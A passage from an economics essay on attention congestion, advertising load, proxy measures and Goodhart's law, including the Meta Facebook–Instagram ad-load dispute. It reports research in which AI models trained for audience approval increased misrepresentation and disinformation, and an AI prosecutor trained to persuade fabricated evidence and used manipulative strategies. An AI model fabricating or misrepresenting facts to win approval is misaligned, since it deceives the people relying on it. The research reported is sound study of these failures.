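Anderson and de Palma (2012) include such rivals in *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age*. Advertisers compete on price within their own sector and for attention with all the others. Advertising is again excessive overall, but its division among sectors is optimal. As more sectors become viable, the volume of advertising levels off at a ceiling, much as the total in the n-user game never passes 12. Volume is highest when people pay moderate attention, probably because an ad nobody notices isn't worth buying, while very attentive shoppers compare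 prices and leave little profit to advertise for. Because prices are lower when people pay more attention, anything that exhausts shoppers' attention could also raise the prices they pay.

The limit of one message per sender is harder to defend. In the worked example, it fails even at a cost of $2, because a second copy raises the chance that the recipient reads at least one copy from 47% to 72%, which is worth about $2.50 to the top sender. At that cost, each of the top 22 senders would gain by writing twice if the others kept to one message. At $1.10, each of the top 59 would gain.

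In *Shouting to Be Heard in Advertising*, Anderson and de Palma drop the limit. More profitable advertisers now send more messages to get noticed, and each advertiser has more reason to repeat itself as the total number of messages grows. The same market can settle into a few advertisers sending many messages each, or many advertisers sending only a few. All of them would prefer fewer messages overall, and a higher cost per message can make every advertiser better off. The sales agent that writes to the office manager for the third time fits this model better than the original.

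### What changes when the senders are AI

Automation most directly reduces the money and effort needed to send a message. *Information Congestion* cited a spam network that could send ten billion emails a day at almost no cost. AI also makes it easy to send messages that used to take some thought, such as a job application or a personal sales letter. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) describes the result in hiring. When another application takes almost no money or effort, applicants apply everywhere and congest the market. Employers then have to work out who would accept an offer, and a cover letter that calls the firm the applicant's first choice doesn't help, because anyone can write that.

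AI may also cut the cost of sending more for some senders than for others. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models AI as a substitute for labour in low-quality content but a complement to it in high-quality work, so poor content becomes much cheaper while good content stays expensive. This violates Anderson and de Palma's assumption that every sender pays the same cost, γ. In the example, the sender ranked ninetieth earns $1.90 if the recipient reads its message. The chance of that is 47%, so sending is worth 89 cents on average, and the sender stays out when the cost is $2. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents for senders like this one and leaves it at $2 for the rest, this sender writes, and some better sender that was only just covering its cost drops out.

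*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) applies the same logic to platforms for creative work. Someone who deploys an AI agent there ignores the extra search costs it creates for everyone else, so welfare could fall even if AI companies had settled every copyright dispute. In this model, search costs rise with the logarithm of AI volume, so each addition does less harm than the one before, whereas in the n-user game every extra message takes the same amount off each of the others. The difference matters because, if the logarithmic model is closer to the truth, most of the damage comes early and further growth adds comparatively little.

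Both main models also assume that each sender decides independently, but agents built on the same AI model may not. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 50 agents, each a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, chose daily between two roads that slowed down as they filled. A shared message named the road that had been emptier the day before and warned that many drivers would probably switch to it. The agents tended to avoid that road, whereas people who read the same warning tended to take it. Sales agents that share a model might likewise all hold back on a busy Monday and all write on Tuesday. An equilibrium in which each agent takes the others' behaviour as given would not capture this.

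AI can also do the reading. In *Information Overload in Monopsony*, Ficco (2004) models many people applying to a single recipient and finds that overload appears when sending applications is easy relative to the technology for processing them. If AI made reading easier as fast as it made writing easier, the two effects might cancel out. Ficco also finds that overload is bounded, and that it is worse when the recipient must process every application than when she may ignore some. An agency that must by law answer every letter is therefore more exposed to overload than the office manager, who can delete hers.

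*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports that reading every message becomes a heavy load for AI agents too as they handle more conversations at once, and that unread requests can stop a whole network of agents from coordinating. It proposes an inbox with rules for what to read, what to keep and how a sender earns priority.

In both main models, past rounds have no effect on later ones. The recipient starts each round with the same willingness to read, adjusted only for what she expects that day's mail to contain, so a deceptive email does no harm to the senders who write next month. This may be accurate enough for time and perhaps attention, but it leaves out the most important part of trust, so the models probably understate the damage to trust.

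Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to make searching and communicating easier but also to create congestion, and they treat the net effect as an empirical question. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also leaves open whether congestion could erase the gains from easier search. It distinguishes search inside a platform, where software can compare everyone with almost no effort, from search outside one. An agent can look through a database of vacant flats without taking up anyone's attention, but if it emails every landlord in town, it takes up a little of each landlord's.

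## When bad proxies and shared use make each other worse

In the message game, five senders destroyed nearly half of the available value even though each one measured its owner's interest perfectly. Real systems rarely have such good measures. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a field test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's executives had chosen its share of all searches as a long-term goal. People in the test got poor results and had to keep trying, so the number of searches per person jumped. Bing was doing better by the chosen measure, although people who get bad results eventually switch to another search engine.

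A bad proxy like this one harms its owner even if no other system draws on the same people. Most of the systems in the office manager's day probably combine a bad proxy with shared use, so it matters whether the two faults simply add up or make each other worse.

### Two faults in one game

The message game can combine a bad proxy with shared use. Its X messages are together worth 12X − X², which is (X − 6)² less than the best possible total. We also assume that the total can fall below zero past twelve messages, because a person who gets too many may close her account.

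A faulty measure might read 16 − X when the true value is 12 − X, for example because it counts opened alerts without subtracting the people who later turn alerts off. A single owner who trusts this measure sends eight messages and loses 4. Five systems with accurate measures send ten and lose 16. Five systems with the faulty measure send more than thirteen and lose about 54, which is worse than sending nothing and more than the 20 they would lose if the two losses simply added up.

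| | Total messages | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner, measure reads 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Five systems, true measures | 10 | 16 |
| Five systems, measures read 16 | 13.3 | 53.8 |
| One owner, measure reads 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Five systems, measures read 8 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

There are two reasons for the jump. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so being six messages over costs 36, more than the 16 for being four over plus the 4 for being two over. Several systems also act on the same error. If the measure reads e too high, n systems overshoot the optimum by

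6(n − 1)/(n + 1) + e·n/(n + 1).

The first term comes from shared use and the second from the bad proxy. The second term is e/2 with one owner and approaches e with many systems, so crowding can nearly double the effect of the same measurement error.

The last two rows of the table show the opposite case. A measure that reads 8 makes a single owner too cautious, but it almost exactly offsets the overuse by five systems. Errors compound when they are in the same direction and at least partly cancel when they are in opposite directions. This rule comes from the arithmetic of an invented game, not from a published study. Errors in the same direction compound whenever each message past the optimum does more damage than the one before. They might not if the damage tapers off, as it does in the model where search costs rise with the logarithm of AI output.

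When two problems partly cancel each other, fixing only one can increase the loss. Here the loss would rise from 0.4 to 16 if somebody corrected all five cautious measures, or to 4 if the five companies merged but kept those measures.

The lucky case may be uncommon, because we should expect errors to lean towards sending too much, at least where rivals respond to a crowded inbox by sending less. Suppose that only one of the five systems has a measure that reads 16. The total settles at about 10.7 messages, and that system earns about 7, when it would have earned 4 with a true measure. It gains because the other four send less as the inbox fills, and their earnings fall from 4 each to less than 2. Economists call this strategic delegation, where an owner can profit by giving an agent a more aggressive target than the owner's real aim. The owner of the faulty system therefore has little reason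 to fix it, and rival owners have some reason to copy it. If they all do, each makes a loss of about 3.6.

### How far a proxy can stray

The game fixes the size of the measurement error. Goodhart's law suggests that the error grows as the optimizer gets stronger. This claim was the less well supported half of the fifth premise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when this happens for a single owner. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and examine how G changes as the owner keeps only the options with the highest M.

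The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a high score still mostly indicates a good option. If large errors are common enough, the top of the ranking fills with options that score well only because the measure is wrong about them. Selecting harder then either stops helping (they call this the weak form of the law) or leads to worse results on the goal (the strong form). When large errors are this common, they roughly estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, picking fewer than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

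Their main results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and add a benign form, in which the measure becomes less and less useful for telling the top options apart but the goal keeps rising. This happens when goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. If the goal has four times the variance of an unrelated error, the goal rises by about four fifths of any increase in the measure. In another of the paper's examples, where large errors tend to occur when the goal is low, optimizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

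Stronger optimization is therefore not harmful in general, even with a flawed proxy. The fifth premise also requires that large errors be common, which has to be tested for each system. Other senders are one likely source of such errors. A company that learned the value of an alert when her phone was quiet will overestimate it once thirty other apps are sending her alerts too.

### Many small pushes

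Manheim (2018) described this kind of error in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, before most current systems existed. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well damages its own results because of what other agents do. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

In his model of group overoptimization, a measure tracks the goal up to some level, and further increases harm the goal. No agent can reach that level alone, but several together can. Suppose the level is 10 and each of five agents can add 3 to the measure. Any three agents are safe together because they add only 9, but a fourth brings the total to 12. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this problem.

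In the threshold model, the agents even share a goal. Each raises its own variable, and the goal improves with the sum of the variables until that sum passes a threshold T, after which the whole sum counts as a loss. If T is 20, five agents at 4 each produce a benefit of 20, and five agents at 5 each produce a loss of 25. The agents can't coordinate because none of them can see the others' variables. Manheim compares them to fishing crews in separate regions who see only their local fish while the whole population nears collapse. A phone owner who puts up with alerts until one evening she turns them all off would have such a threshold. A threshold is more dangerous than the smooth decline in the message game because a smooth decline gives some warning.

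Manheim's third model, resource contention, concerns wasted money. Agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each share equals the agent's bid divided by the sum of all bids. Suppose two companies each have 10 to spend. If both bid 1 for advertising space, each gets half of it and has 9 left to spend on using it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. The waste remains even if both companies want exactly the same thing. However, the higher bids do not use up any more of the audience's attention, so the waste is not evidence that anyone is overusing it.

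He also observes that agents usually find it easier and more rewarding to push on something nobody else is pushing yet. That would explain why a sender facing a crowded inbox might switch to text messages, and why the crowding tends to spread.

These are toy models, which show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Manheim considered the failures seen by 2018 minimally disruptive but expected more sophisticated agents to make them worse. He also doubted that limiting how hard each agent optimizes would prevent failures caused by agents interacting.

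### Competition that favours the proxy

So far, the proxies have stayed the same while systems competed. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) simulates what happens when competition also decides which methods survive. His examples are scientists judged by publications and hospitals judged by patient numbers.

The simulation has 100 agents, each with some talent and a method of working. Braganza represents the proxy and the goal as two directions and each method as an arrow somewhere between them. When the two directions are 45 degrees apart, a unit of effort aimed entirely at the proxy produces 1 unit of proxy and 0.71 units of goal, while a unit aimed entirely at the goal produces 0.71 units of proxy and 1 unit of goal. Agents decide how hard to work by watching how the others score. Agents whose proxy score is below a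 survival threshold risk removal, and each replacement copies a surviving agent's method with a small random change.

Methods drift towards the proxy even though no agent decides to game it. Agents devoted to the goal, even talented ones, drop out more often, and fewer newcomers copy them. Fiercer competition speeds up the drift. But agents would have less reason to work without any competition, so they advance the goal most when competition is moderate, with about 60% of agents below the line. When competition is fiercer than that, many agents give up.

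If the agents also care about the goal for its own sake, the drift stops partway. After 10,000 rounds, their methods settle at about the same point at any level of competition, and the best level of competition falls to about 20% below the line. Braganza calls this lock-in, because agents who value the goal and know they are serving it badly stay where they are. When he let agents choose their methods directly, caring about the goal kept them about twice as far from the proxy.

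The finding that moderate competition is best depends on an assumption about how people value winning, and it disappears when Braganza replaces that assumption with a simpler one. The partial halt survives the change. For AI systems, the halt may matter most, since software pursues the goal only to the extent that its designers build that in. But Braganza's agents compete for rank and don't use up a shared resource, so his model shows that competition can make a proxy worse but does not test whether a worse proxy and shared use make each other worse.

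### What one company's test cannot see

Companies test many changes before launching them, but the tests can miss the damage. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with a group that doesn't get it. If the two senders in the message game had each run such a test before going from three messages to four, both would have launched the change, because each extra message raised the earnings of the company that sent it.

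Both tests would have been accurate, with gains of 2 and 1, yet the two launches leave the companies a combined 4 worse off. The harm from each launch falls on the other company, so the launching company's test doesn't measure it. The other company's test can't detect it either, because the rival's extra message reaches both of its groups equally and cancels out of the comparison.

Textbook A/B testing assumes that treating one group leaves the other unaffected. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) points out that tests on advertisers clearly break this assumption, since all the ads compete for the same space, and reports biases of unpredictable size. An ad platform can redesign such a test because it holds the data for both groups, but the first sender can't get access to the second sender's accounts by redesigning its test.

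Longer tests fix a different problem. The effect of a change during an experiment doesn't always predict its effect once users have changed their behaviour, as Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warn in *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper from Google. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the effects of changing the number of ads on the music service Pandora could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year. Averages can also hide a loss of users. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes a case in which clicks per active user rise at first and then return to normal, so the change looks harmless even though the number of active users is shrinking.

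Large companies have ways to catch this within their own products. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, explains that Facebook runs thousands of tests a day and keeps a holdout group, users who see none of the changes, to measure the combined effect of many tests over the years. Meta also ran a year-long test of notifications. But people in a holdout group still get everyone else's messages. The same limit applies to ad blindness, the habit of ignoring ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured it as a change in people's willingness to interact with ads on Google's own results page. If bad ads there also taught people to ignore ads on a newspaper's site, Google's measurement would not include the harm to the newspaper.

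### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known experiment on competing AI systems and honesty is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). The title alludes to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everybody worse off. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

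For each source text, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a different biography, read both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message the majority preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Each trained model then competed against the untrained version on 1,024 new source texts per task, and a larger model, GPT-4o, judged whether the messages were harmful.

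The table lists results for the simpler method first and text feedback second. A gain of 7.5 points means the trained model won 57.5% of its contests.

| Task and model | Gain in wins (points) | Harm counted | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
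| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also became more common, rising from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour increased slightly but stayed below 2%. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by up to 29% while Llama won more often.

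The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 189% more disinformation, do belong together and are the paper's strongest result. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

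"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a message contained numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78. Some of the changes are small enough to be noise. GPT-4o judged each set of messages three times. For Llama's sales pitches, it flagged misrepresentation in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after text feedback. Most of the 14% rise comes from the single 1.76% reading.

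El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models again learned to win. Populism and misrepresentation increased again, by an average of 19% and 18%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three cases. El and Zou accept that disinformation and unsafe encouragement depend on the audience.

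They also checked the gains with 38 people, who compared pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, which closely matches the simulated gain. So the training did make the pitches more appealing to humans, but the participants were not judging honesty and had no chance to buy the product and find it disappointing.

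### Does it take a rival?

The experiment has less to do with competition than the paper's title suggests. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, which learned from whichever one the audience preferred. This is ordinary preference training, which developers use to tune chatbots on people's choices between two answers. El and Zou did not vary the number of rivals or include a comparison group trained without one. The contests also did not use up a shared resource, since a misleading post did not make the audience warier of the next one. The results are good evidence of a bad proxy, because audience approval rewards some false claims, but they provide little evidence about shared use or whether the two problems make each other worse.

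An experiment found similar harm without a rival. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror, and the prosecutor's only substantial reward was for moving the juror towards conviction. After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror, the prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. The number of different manipulative or deceptive strategies per trial rose by more than a quarter. Honest logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but fabrication earned the same reward for the same shift.

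*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) links alignment failures to instructions alone. In its 3,600 trials, AI models in fictional companies worked under profit-oriented system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). So a single owner with a crude target can get these failures even without competitors.

Competition may still affect whether anyone corrects the problem. Wei and colleagues found that telling the model which strategies were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Deducting reward for each forbidden strategy worked better and cut their use by about 55%, though the prosecutor became much less persuasive than one trained without the penalty. Combining the penalty with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model worked best, cutting forbidden strategies by 60% to 72% and preserving more of the persuasiveness. A company with no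 rivals could accept a less persuasive model, but one that shares its customers with less scrupulous sellers might lose sales to them, as the true measures lost to the faulty one in the message game. Testing this would require training some models against rivals and others alone, then comparing how much they deceive at the same level of persuasiveness.

Competition can also improve matters. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals exactly. The example is a doctor whose diagnostic models each come from a different drug company. Each model's goal includes the patient's recovery but is slightly biased toward its maker's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out when the models' goals are averaged, and the average matches the doctor's goal. Collina and colleagues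 prove that when some weighted mix of the systems' goals comes close to the user's, then under certain further conditions she does about as well in equilibrium as she would with one perfectly aligned system. One version of the result requires only that she evaluate all the systems and then use the best one.

As in the cancelling half of the rule, the errors of different systems offset each other when they point in different directions. If every company's AI also preferred longer consultations, no weighting could average out that preference. The theoretical model also doesn't account for the doctor's time, so she can question ten systems as easily as one.

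## Advertising load under one owner and under several

The message game predicts that several owners will send more messages than a single owner would. Social media advertising is the closest thing to a field test, because Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram and sets the ad load on each (the share of what a person sees that is advertising). In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta for monopolizing social networking and asked the court to make it give up Instagram and WhatsApp. The 2025 trial therefore raised the question of whether two separate companies would show people more ads or fewer. Katz and Allcott (2025) recount in *Digital Media Mergers* that an expert for the FTC argued that joint ownership had raised ad load, while an expert for Meta argued that a split would raise it.

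### Ads as a price

Facebook and Instagram earn nearly all their money from ads, so economists treat ads as the price of using them. In the standard model of media markets, each viewer watches one channel, and an advertiser can reach her only by buying from that channel. Channels therefore compete for viewers but not for advertisers, and a channel with too many ads loses viewers. More channels should mean fewer ads, just as more bakeries should mean cheaper bread. If the model is right, the fifth premise is wrong about advertising, because adding systems would reduce the number of ads each person sees.

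Anderson and Peitz (2020; journal version 2023) point out in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity* that advertising time on American television rose over several decades even as many channels were added. They change the standard model so that viewers divide their time among several platforms and retain only a limited number of the ads they see. The result resembles the model in *Information Congestion*, with platforms between the senders and the reader.

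Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer remembers at most five ads an hour, and that if she sees more, she remembers a random five. If a platform shows *a* ads an hour, its least keen advertiser will pay 20 − *a* cents for an ad that she remembers, and every advertiser pays the same price. At five ads an hour, she remembers them all, so each ad sells for 15 cents and the platform earns 75 cents an hour. At eight ads, the least keen advertiser will pay only 12 cents for a remembered ad, and the viewer remembers five of the eight, so each ad sells for 7.5 cents and the platform earns 60 cents an hour.

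A single owner of all the platforms would therefore stop at five ads. If it showed more, the viewer would still retain only five, and each extra ad would go to an advertiser willing to pay less, lowering the price of every ad. Anderson and Peitz show that the same reasoning holds whenever advertisers' demand falls as the price rises, so a monopolist never shows more ads than the viewer's attention span allows.

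If three owners each have a third of her time and all show five ads an hour, each earns 25 cents for every hour she spends across the three. If one moves to six, its earnings rise to about 26.3 cents because its ads make up more of what she retains, and the other two fall to about 23.4 cents each. All three have the same reason to add ads, so they end up at eight an hour.

| Separate owners | Ads an hour on each platform | Share of ads she retains | Price of one ad | Revenue from an hour of her time |
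| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 15¢ | 75¢ |
| 2 | 6.7 | 75% | 10¢ | 67¢ |
| 3 | 8 | 63% | 7.5¢ | 60¢ |
| 5 | 8.9 | 56% | 6.3¢ | 56¢ |

The example keeps her viewing time fixed. In the full model, she also spends less time on platforms with more ads, which limits ad load. Anderson and Peitz prove that a new platform still raises ad load on every existing one, as long as viewers were already seeing more ads than they could retain. If most viewers could retain everything they saw, a new platform would lower ad load, which is the standard prediction.

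### Small platforms and poor ones

A platform with most of the viewer's time bears most of the harm from any ads it adds, so it shows fewer per hour than a smaller platform does. In the example, if one platform has three quarters of her time and another has the rest, the large one shows about five ads an hour and the small one about eight. The same is true of Hardin's herdsmen, because the one who owns most of the herd loses the most when the pasture is grazed bare.

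Anderson and Peitz find some support for this in American television, where cable networks carried more advertising than the larger broadcast networks, but they call the overall evidence mixed. On social media, the larger platform seems to carry more advertising. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a sample of American Facebook users browsing on desktop, ads made up 12.8% of the feed on Facebook, 11.4% on X and 8.7% on Reddit. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook, so the participants probably spent more time there than on X or Reddit, and the model predicts that Facebook would show them the fewest ads. The result doesn't support the model, though it may only mean that Meta is better at selling ads.

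In the model, more ads do not always leave viewers worse off, because viewers also like variety. If all the platforms are equally good, viewers gain from a new one even though every platform then carries more ads. They can lose if the new platform is worse than the others. In the paper's example, good platforms give an eighth of their time to ads. After weaker platforms enter, the good ones give a sixth and the weaker ones a third, and viewers are worse off. The example shows only that such a loss is possible, since it uses about 1.6 good platforms and a seventh of a weak one. The loss is clearer when a public broadcaster starts to carry advertising, because viewers get no new programmes and ad load rises on every other channel too.

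A new platform can also hurt viewers when ads are useful to them, even if it is as good as the existing platforms. As platforms multiply and show more ads, they bring in advertisers with less to offer, so the average ad gets worse. Viewers who can choose how many ads to take in respond by taking in fewer, as the reader in *Information Congestion* does.

### Two forces in a merger

A merger reverses these effects in Anderson and Peitz's model. The merged company bears more of the loss from ad clutter, so it shows fewer ads, and its rivals then do the same. But a company that owns two platforms people switch between also has a reason to show more ads.

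Suppose Instagram shows more ads. Some users leave, and a few of them go to Facebook, where Meta can still sell ads to them. An independent Instagram would lose all the revenue from those users, so joint ownership gives Meta a reason to show more ads. But the extra ad space on Instagram also lowers the price that advertisers will pay on Facebook. Meta bears that loss and an independent Instagram would not, so joint ownership also gives Meta a reason to show fewer ads. The net effect depends on how readily users and advertisers switch between the two platforms.

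A lower ad load is not necessarily good for the public. *Attention Oligopoly* (Prat and Valletti, 2022) models platforms as brokers who sell access to people's attention. When fewer platforms control that access, they may sell fewer ads at higher prices, and the advertisers who drop out tend to be new firms. Consumers may then pay more for what they buy.

### What people did with the time

*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) measures how users switch. The researchers worked on Meta's behalf in the FTC case and used internal Meta data. They say Meta did not fund the paper.

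In May 2023, 3,500 American Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users, all with Android phones, joined an experiment and installed an app that tracked their phone use. A random half of each group received $4 for every hour they cut from their Facebook or Instagram use over four weeks. From the second week on, the paid Facebook users spent 56 fewer minutes a day on Facebook than the unpaid ones, and the paid Instagram users spent 35 fewer on Instagram. The table gives the diversion ratios.

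| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5% | 13% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| All other apps | 18% | 5% |

Time off the phone means the rest of the day, including time spent on laptops, television, sleep and dinner. The 29% and several of the smaller figures are imprecise. The figure for switching from Instagram to Facebook fell from 21% to 13% when the researchers weighted their sample to resemble Meta's users, because they had recruited too many people who used both.

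Katz and Allcott, who had no role in the litigation, reach similar ratios from a different experiment. In the autumn of 2020, researchers studying the presidential election paid randomly chosen people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. About 5% of the lost Facebook time went to Instagram and about 10% of the lost Instagram time went to Facebook, although the second figure could be anything from zero to 29%. Meta was involved in this study too, because it placed the invitations in users' feeds.

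The results support the first premise more than they may seem to. When Facebook takes an extra hour, no single app loses much, but other phone apps together lose about 60% of that hour. For Instagram, the figure is about 70%. The loss is spread across many apps, as it is across many herdsmen who share a pasture. Putting any two of these apps under one owner, or separating them, therefore changes little on the users' side, because most of the effect falls on apps that belong to somebody else.

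The ratios hurt the FTC's case, which defined the market as personal social networking, mainly Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Goodman and colleagues calculate that if those three were each other's only real substitutes, over 90% of the time lost by Facebook or Instagram would go to the other. In November 2025 James Boasberg, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta currently holds a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling concerned Meta's market power, so it did not settle whether separate owners would show more ads.

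### How little ads drive people away

Since 2013 Meta has kept a random group of Facebook users, about 0.5% of the total, who see no ads. Instagram has a similar group. In the data Goodman and colleagues analyse, Facebook's ad-free group had more than two million people, who spent 9% more time on Facebook than users who saw the normal number of ads. The difference on Instagram was 4%. Averaged over the range from no ads to the normal number, a 1% increase in ad load reduces time by about 0.09% on Facebook and 0.04% on Instagram. Both figures, which economists call elasticities, are very low.

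In June 2023 Meta removed some people from the ad-free group on Facebook. Use fell by 6.9% among those who began to see the normal number of ads, and by 2.3% among those who saw 39% as many. The drop was roughly proportional to the number of ads, with no sign, at least up to the current level, of a threshold like Manheim's beyond which people suddenly give up.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues obtained a similar result without Meta's help. Their 1,810 participants installed a browser extension, which hid most Facebook ads for one randomly chosen group. That group's ad load fell by 82%, but their active time on Facebook rose by only 6%. The effect remained small over nineteen weeks. Facebook kept supplying the same number of ads, and the extension kept hiding them. The researchers also tracked time on X, Reddit and other sites and found little evidence that people moved between Facebook and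 its competitors. However, the extension worked only in desktop browsers, and most people use these services on their phones.

We can use these numbers to estimate how much users' switching between apps matters in a merger. If Instagram showed 10% more ads, people would spend about 0.4% less time there, or four minutes less in every 1,000, and about half a minute of that would go to Facebook. Meta's own researchers think the total effect on time is about half as large again, because people also leave when their friends do. Even so, Facebook would recover little of the time Instagram lost.

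If ads drive so few people away, it is a little puzzling that Meta doesn't show far more. Goodman and colleagues calculate that its most profitable ad load would be seven to ten times the current one if it only had to worry about losing users one by one. Meta seems to hold back mostly because extra ads perform worse. According to internal documents from the case, each added ad is less relevant than the ones before it, and showing 1% more ads reduces the click rate by about 0.2%.

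That second figure is a small measured sign of the congestion in Anderson and Peitz's model, but it comes from within one company. Their model requires that ads on one platform also make people respond less to ads on another. Somebody could test this directly by comparing how often members of the ad-free groups click on ads elsewhere.

### The same ad twice

An experiment by Katz and Allcott comes somewhat closer. When one company owns two platforms, it can avoid showing a person the same ad on both. When the platforms have separate owners, one company may not know which ads the other has shown. To measure the effect of repetition, Katz and Allcott bought Facebook and Instagram ads for 15 popular products, including Tide Pods and Nescafé, in February and March 2025. They formed 120 audiences of about 1,300 people each. Half received one week-long campaign, and the other half received two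 identical campaigns at once.

When both campaigns reached the same people, they competed for the same clicks, and each ad was 28% less likely to be clicked than an ad in a single campaign. Paying for the second campaign therefore brought an advertiser only about 43% more clicks than the first alone.

This is a measured externality of the kind in the third premise, though a narrow one. Either people tire of the same ad or those inclined to click have already done so, and neither would show that people tire of advertising in general. Both campaigns also ran on Meta's platforms. Anderson and Peitz's model excludes this effect because its advertisers time their ads so that nobody sees one twice.

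### Simulating a split

Nobody has observed Facebook and Instagram under separate owners with today's audiences and advertising. Both teams therefore put their measurements into economic models and calculated what a split would do.

| Simulation | Change in Facebook's ad load | Change in Instagram's ad load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goodman and colleagues, advertisers never switch between the two | −0.1% | −0.3% |
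| The same, advertisers switch in line with market shares | +3.7% | +9.8% |
| The same, all advertisers who leave Instagram go to Facebook | +6.4% | +104% |
| Katz and Allcott, the two companies coordinate to avoid repeats | +1.8% | +38% |
| The same, without coordination | +9.4% | +46% |

The first three rows differ because Goodman and colleagues had no data on how readily advertisers switch, so they tried every possibility. At one extreme a split changes almost nothing, and at the other Instagram doubles its ads. Users' net benefit from the two platforms rises by 0.03% in the first row and falls by 1% in the second and 4.4% in the third. Users never gain more than 1% in any of their further checks. When they run the model with the FTC's definition of the market, users always gain from a split, because two companies that share so many users would have to compete for them by showing fewer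 ads.

In Katz and Allcott's model, Instagram's ad load rises much more than Facebook's. About 88% of adult Instagram users also used Facebook in 2020, but only 56% of Facebook users used Instagram. An independent Instagram would therefore compete with Facebook for advertisers over almost its entire audience. Without coordination, each platform has a further reason to add ads, since the extra ones tend to reach people who have not already seen the same ad on the other platform.

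The increases fit the fourth premise. A joint owner sets the ad load that earns the two platforms the most together, and separate owners exceed it. But Katz and Allcott's figures imply that, with coordinated ads, this overuse costs the platforms together only about $1.50 a year per user, less than 1% of their advertising revenue. Users lose about $10 and advertisers gain about $9 from lower prices. In the message game, by comparison, going from one owner to two destroyed a ninth of the value.

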